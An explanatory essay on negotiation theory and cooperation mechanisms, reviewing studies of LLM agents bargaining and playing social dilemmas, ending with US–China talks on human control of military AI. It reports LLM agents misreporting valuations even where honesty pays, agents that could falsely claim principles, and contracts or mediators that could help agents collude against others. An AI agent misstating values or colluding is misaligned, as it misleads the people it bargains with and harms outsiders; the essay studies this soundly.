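In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) applies this idea to people with different moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animal welfare and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to an anti-poverty charity. Victoria cares a little about poverty too, but not enough to give that much for its sake alone.

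Suppose the donation costs Victoria 4 points, and she values the help to the poor at 1 and Paul's change of diet at 6. Donating would leave her 3 points worse off without the deal and 3 points better off with it. Paul can make a similar calculation with his own numbers. Both think the trade improves the world, but for different reasons.

A search for shared values could miss this opportunity. If Victoria and Paul voted on statements in Polis, the consensus score would favour the ones they both accepted, which might not include their strongest convictions. The council would do better to record what each person cares about most, including where they differ.

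Moral trades are also hard to police. Paul could eat meat when Victoria isn't there, or he might have been planning to give it up anyway, in which case she gets nothing for her money. People could even pretend to be planning something others find immoral so that they are paid not to do it. Ord mentions the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a modus vivendi, an agreement that each side accepts as a means to its own ends, and an overlapping consensus, in which the parties collaborate "for the right reasons". Under a modus vivendi, neither side has a reason to keep its promise once breaking it would serve its ends better.

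### Declaring values instead of points

Maria and Tom could have AI agents negotiate for them. To find the best deal, the agents could reveal their users' utility functions, which score every outcome using a formula or a table, like the table of points. Or they could reveal their own source code, so that each could check how the other will behave.

Edelman and colleagues propose that agents built on large language models make "value-based commitments" to each other instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. They argue that revealing a utility function suits only agents that pursue a fixed set of preferences, and that revealing source code suits only software agents. A language model's code would also be a poor guide to its behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them.

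They prefer values mainly because a value carries information about both the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in many circumstances. The table of points covers only nine outcomes. If Maria's agent says that she wants her children to play safely near other children, Tom's agent could suggest a walled playground on the far side of the park, an outcome that isn't in the table. And if the builders later find a buried pipe where the playground should go, Tom's agent will have some idea of what Maria's agent will ask for.

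In the second part of the proposal, agents could judge a possible agreement by whether they could justify it to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it, as well as by what they would gain. Edelman and colleagues worry that agents which only maximise their users' preferences could escalate a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks.

However, unless something backs a declared value, an agent loses nothing by acting against it, and the declaration is cheap talk. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles, how to assess a negotiator's integrity, and how to define value-based commitments precisely enough to prove that they lead to cooperation. Without answers to these questions, the proposal gives agents little reason to believe each other's declarations.

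Sincere declarations can also cause trouble, because two parties may both value fairness and each interpret it in their own favour. The American Political Science Association task force cites research showing that most people strongly dislike settling even slightly below what they think is fair. In one experiment, 35 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal, but only 4 per cent did when negotiators had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their opinion of their own case had apparently been a bigger obstacle to agreement than any real conflict of interest.

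### When disclosure backfires

Suppose Maria shows Tom her points and he keeps his own secret. He now knows how much she wants the road closed. Because he wants it closed too, he can pretend to want it open and then "concede" it in return for an all-day ban on music and a medium playground. Maria gets 40 points, no worse than the compromise she would have expected, and Tom gets 70. Compared with the best honest deal, he gains 10 points and she loses 20.

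Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often negotiators lose by sharing information. In Thompson's study, negotiators who gave information did not disadvantage themselves. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990), in *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes*, found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient, and that the amount each party shared didn't affect its portion of the gains. But Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999), in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, found in two experiments that revealing preferences hurt the negotiators who did it. Experienced negotiators also did much better than naive ones, particularly when the issues were competitive and the incentives large.

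Openness may be fairly safe when there is a lot to gain by trading and little to gain by cheating, which would reconcile these results. What people reveal probably matters too. Telling a seller that you care more about fast delivery than price helps the seller design a better offer, while revealing the most you would pay mainly helps the seller charge that amount.

The parties' motives also affect whether information is useful. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), cooperatively motivated pairs exchanged information while working toward a settlement, while individualistic pairs shared little. Cooperative pairs who exchanged more information also tended to see the other side more accurately, but individualistic pairs did not. Perhaps the individualists misled each other, or didn't believe what they heard. Either way, declaring values may work best for people who already intend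 to cooperate.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverly designed procedure might seem able to make honesty safe. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in one basic kind of bargaining, no procedure can do this without losing some worthwhile deals. The theorem has these conditions:

- One seller has one indivisible item, and there is one buyer.
- Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Their valuations are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a continuous range.
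- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance whether a sale would be worthwhile.
- Both care only about their own expected gain in money, and will misstate their valuation if it pays.
- Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure produces a sale in every case where the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. This applies to haggling, sealed offers, and an AI mediator that keeps both sides' secrets.

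Suppose Maria is selling a garden bench that is worth $40 to her and $60 to Tom, and a mediator asks both for their valuations. If Tom's answer affects what he pays, he has a reason to give a lower figure. The mediator could keep both of them honest by charging Tom Maria's figure and paying Maria Tom's figure. Tom then pays $40 and Maria receives $60, so somebody has to contribute the missing $20. The theorem implies that no scheme can guarantee every worthwhile sale, keep both sides honest and willing to take part, and also avoid a shortfall on average.

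The loss can be modest. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure then produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but still achieves 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain.

The conditions also show when declarations could help. If Tom and Maria both knew that the bench was worth at most $45 to her and at least $55 to him, the ranges would no longer overlap, and a fixed price of $50 would always work. If each were certain the other would never lie, the theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes that people lie when they benefit from it. Agents with a verifiable commitment to honesty could therefore make deals that purely self-interested agents would miss. But Edelman and colleagues leave open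 how to verify that commitment.

### How language models bargain with private information

Two papers from 2026 compare the behavior of LLM agents with what bargaining theory recommends. The agents exchanged offers or bids rather than declarations of their users' values, so the results are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations. In each one, a buyer and a seller negotiated how much the buyer would order and what it would pay, and the buyer knew something about customer demand that the seller didn't. The prompts explained the payoffs and probabilities but not which offers to make. The researchers compared the results with an equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy and what it has learned so far.

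The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, before counting the cost of delay, achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because only the buyer had private information. However, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the experiment's rules, the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this cost as a stress test, and real agents that can exchange offers in seconds might lose much less.

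The least capable group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the most capable. A simple automatic check of whether a contract is profitable would catch these mistakes.

Capability was a poorer predictor of who got the larger share. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, Qwen's most capable model was the weakest seller, keeping 27 per cent. Two users with identical interests could therefore get quite different deals by choosing different companies' agents.

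The division depended even more on how patient the prompts said each side was, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A firm can instruct its agent to bargain as if the firm were more or less patient than it really is. Liang and Xu found that choosing this level of patience well noticeably raised the firm's payoff, and that the best level varied by model and role. A similar incentive could lead firms to misstate their values.

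Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether formal rules improve negotiation, using two models and 30 trials for each condition. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97 per cent of trials and the other in about 93 per cent. With a structured procedure, both always reached agreement, a difference of only one or two negotiations per model. An attempt at fair division among three parties worked in just 4.2 per cent of trials, too few to give usable results.

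They also ran an auction in which a bidder can never gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. In the standard version, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below one's valuation risks losing the item without lowering the price. One model bid its exact valuation every time. The other did so in only 3.3 per cent of trials, though its bids were usually close and the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. A model may therefore misreport its valuation even when the rules give it no reason to.

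## Cooperation that does not depend on shared values

Maria and Tom could get the park cleaned without learning anything about each other's values. They could sign a contract under which anyone who stays at home pays 2 to the other. Maria would then get 2 by clearing litter and 1 by staying at home, whatever Tom does. If Tom stays at home, his payment brings her to 2 if she goes out, and their payments cancel out if she stays in too.

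On one view, most cooperation happens because incentives, conventions and enforcement make it worthwhile, so there is no need to look for shared values. Looking for them may even do harm if it leads one group to impose its values on another.

### How a mediator works

*CoopEval*, by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, tests contracts and several other mechanisms on AI agents. One of these is a mediator, a third party that follows a public plan to play on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. These are Maria's payoffs.

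| Maria's choice | Tom delegates | Tom cooperates | Tom defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Maria never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and she does better if Tom delegates too. This depends on the mediator's plan for when only one player delegates. If the mediator cooperated for Tom when only he delegated, Maria could defect and get 3.

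In the experiment, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every agent accepted it.

### What the experiment found

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts as two because it was tested with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to maximise its own total points.

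The first column of figures below is the average payoff, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The second comes from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The researchers didn't run this simulation for reputation. The last column comes from a separate test on a stag hunt with a top payoff of 5.

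| Mechanism | Dilemmas: all models | Dilemmas: after switching | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | not tested | 4.89 |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 0.32 | not tested | 4.96 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

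Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators restored most of the lost payoff, and the weaker models accounted for much of the remaining gap. With mediators, Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86, while GPT-4o averaged 0.24.

The order is nearly reversed in the stag hunt, where reputation helped most and contracts least. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model still had trouble coordinating under contracts, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for them. Agents that already want the same outcome may need only a reason to expect each other to cooperate.

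Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, and a contract can raise the total while leaving one party worse off. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

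### Why defection can survive

Some games have an equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, that is worse for every player than some other outcome. The paper also proves that with a mediator or a contract, the players can reach the payoffs of any such better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with the fuller records, also make this possible if another round is likely enough.

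The proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan that leads to the better outcome. The same kind of threat gave selfish players a reason to cooperate in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism:

- In the repeated game, if Tom is going to defect in every round, Maria loses 1 each time she cooperates.
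- If Tom won't use the mediator and always defects, Maria gets 1 whether she delegates or defects.
- If Tom won't sign the contract, it never takes effect, so Maria gains nothing by signing.

Maria loses nothing by delegating to a mediator or signing a contract, but in the repeated game she has to risk a point to find out whether Tom will cooperate. This may be one reason mediators and contracts did better than repetition.

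The mechanisms have turned a social dilemma into a coordination problem, so the players' expectations of each other matter again. Cheap talk alone can't make that change, as the paper points out. But once a contract is available, a message such as "I'll sign if you will" could help the players coordinate.

The results for reputation departed from the theory. A higher chance of future rounds should make cooperation more attractive, but in the prisoner's dilemma with partners' records only, raising that chance from 70 to 90 per cent lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32 points. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

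### What the experiment leaves out

The instruction to maximise points rules out agents that care about their partners or would feel bad about letting them down. The experiment therefore shows that contracts and mediators can work without shared values, but not whether shared values would have helped.

The researchers made this choice because a contract that works for selfish agents doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Developers can train or instruct an agent to be considerate, but only if they want to, and other agents can exploit a considerate agent. In the simulation without mechanisms, the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, died out.

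Concern for others could still reduce the fine needed to get people to cooperate. Suppose Maria's guilt at letting Tom down would take 0.6 from her payoff. If he clears litter, she still prefers to stay at home, which is worth 2.4 to her, while joining him is worth 2. A fine of 0.5 without the guilt would also be too small, since staying at home would be worth 2.5. With both, staying at home is worth 1.9, so she joins him.

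This assumes the fine does not reduce her guilt. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres in Haifa began fining them for it. Some may have felt they were now paying for the extra time.

Contracts also work only if the parties can compensate each other. If the two sisters both treasure their mother's ring, there may be no payment that would make up for losing it. A mechanism that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude against everyone else, a risk the paper acknowledges.

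### Living together without agreeing

Some philosophers and legal scholars apply similar reasoning to whole societies. In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, John Gray defends a modus vivendi, a set of institutions that let different ways of life coexist peacefully. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, Gray bases this on value pluralism, the idea that there are many human goods and some can't be compared in value. If a life of religious devotion and a life of artistic freedom are both good and neither is better, there may be no single ideal regime for people to agree on.

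The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people can settle a particular case without agreeing on a fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, Maria and Tom want a fence for different reasons, and the council can build it without deciding whose reason is better. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996) opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

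People can also agree on an abstract principle without agreeing on how to apply it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who disagree about particular cases can write "freedom of speech" into a constitution, and how people who disagree about principles can later accept the same ruling. Taiwan's consultation on Uber produced an abstract agreement on fair regulation and a specific one on liability insurance.

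A specific agreement is limited because it covers only the case at hand. If the fence has to move, Maria's and Tom's reasons matter again, and those reasons favor different outcomes. The value-based commitments that Edelman and colleagues propose are meant to handle such unexpected changes better.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply this line of thought to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject the assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics, and they point to disagreements that persist despite education and debate. In their view, societies hold together through conventions, norms and institutions, such as traffic laws and courts. People may obey a rule they dislike because they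 accept the process behind it, fear punishment, benefit from the rule or simply obey out of habit.

They also think the search for one correct set of values can do harm. It may become coercive by treating people who don't fit the chosen values as mistaken, and it draws effort away from the practical work of managing conflict. Instead, they want different communities to shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by society, and authority over AI to be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

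This is a strong objection to building AI on one universal ethics, but a weaker one to looking for overlap in people's values. Neighbours can discover that they all want a clean park without agreeing on an ethical theory. The paper's evidence is also mostly historical. Societies have survived deep disagreement, but they also shared some values, so their survival doesn't show that shared values made no difference.

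### What enforcement rests on

John Rawls thought that a modus vivendi was too fragile. His example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, toleration would end as soon as one side became strong enough. Cooperation in a repeated game has the same weakness, because it lasts only while each side can punish the other.

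Rawls's alternative was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support toleration because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Neither would have a reason to abandon toleration after winning a majority. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work, presents both this idea and Sunstein's as ways to make progress when the deepest moral debates can't be resolved. Sunstein's judges may need to agree only on who wins the case, rather than on political principles as Rawls requires.

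Gray's critics doubt that a modus vivendi can do without shared principles. Roger Hausheer objects in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism* that groups also disagree about what peaceful coexistence requires, and that a warrior class might prefer to dominate or die fighting. Mehta (1997) argues in *Pluralism After Liberalism* that under modern conditions any reasonably decent modus vivendi would look more liberal than Gray supposes.

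In *CoopEval*, software carried out every contract and followed each mediator's plan exactly. Outside a simulation, somebody has to collect fines, and punishing a defector burdens the punisher while benefiting the whole group. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others are known as second-order free riders. A group could pay an enforcer, but then someone has to make sure that the enforcer does the job and doesn't take bribes.

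Leibo and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that the arrangements that protect pluralism often depend on widely held norms about procedure and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. In one of their examples, the US government forced schools to desegregate without needing opponents to share its values. But it could do this only because enough officials and soldiers followed orders, whatever they thought of the policy.

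They needed a norm about whose orders to follow, which is different from a shared view of racial equality. An official may obey a court mainly because everyone else is expected to obey it. Enforcement therefore seems to require common expectations and some trust in the process. Shared values can support both, but so can habit and self-interest.

### Human control of military AI

Leibo and colleagues warn that people can easily endorse a goal such as preventing human extinction as a slogan, but that making it concrete forces them to choose who bears which burdens. Talks between the United States and China in November 2026 reached a similar point.

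President Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

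Bessent's wording left the agreement's scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of not launching a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish might break the first rule but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

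The two governments had been more specific in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a bilateral AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced the dialogue. These commitments are modest and have no stated penalty for breaking them, but each side can easily see whether the other attends a meeting or answers a call.

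How much the common aim helps depends on the two governments' incentives. If each prefers that both keep humans in charge, they are in a stag hunt, and a clear public statement by both could be enough to reassure them. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by being the only one to let machines decide. There is some reason to fear the second case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

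Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still approve each strike, so both governments could claim to be keeping the agreement even if nobody had time to question the machine.
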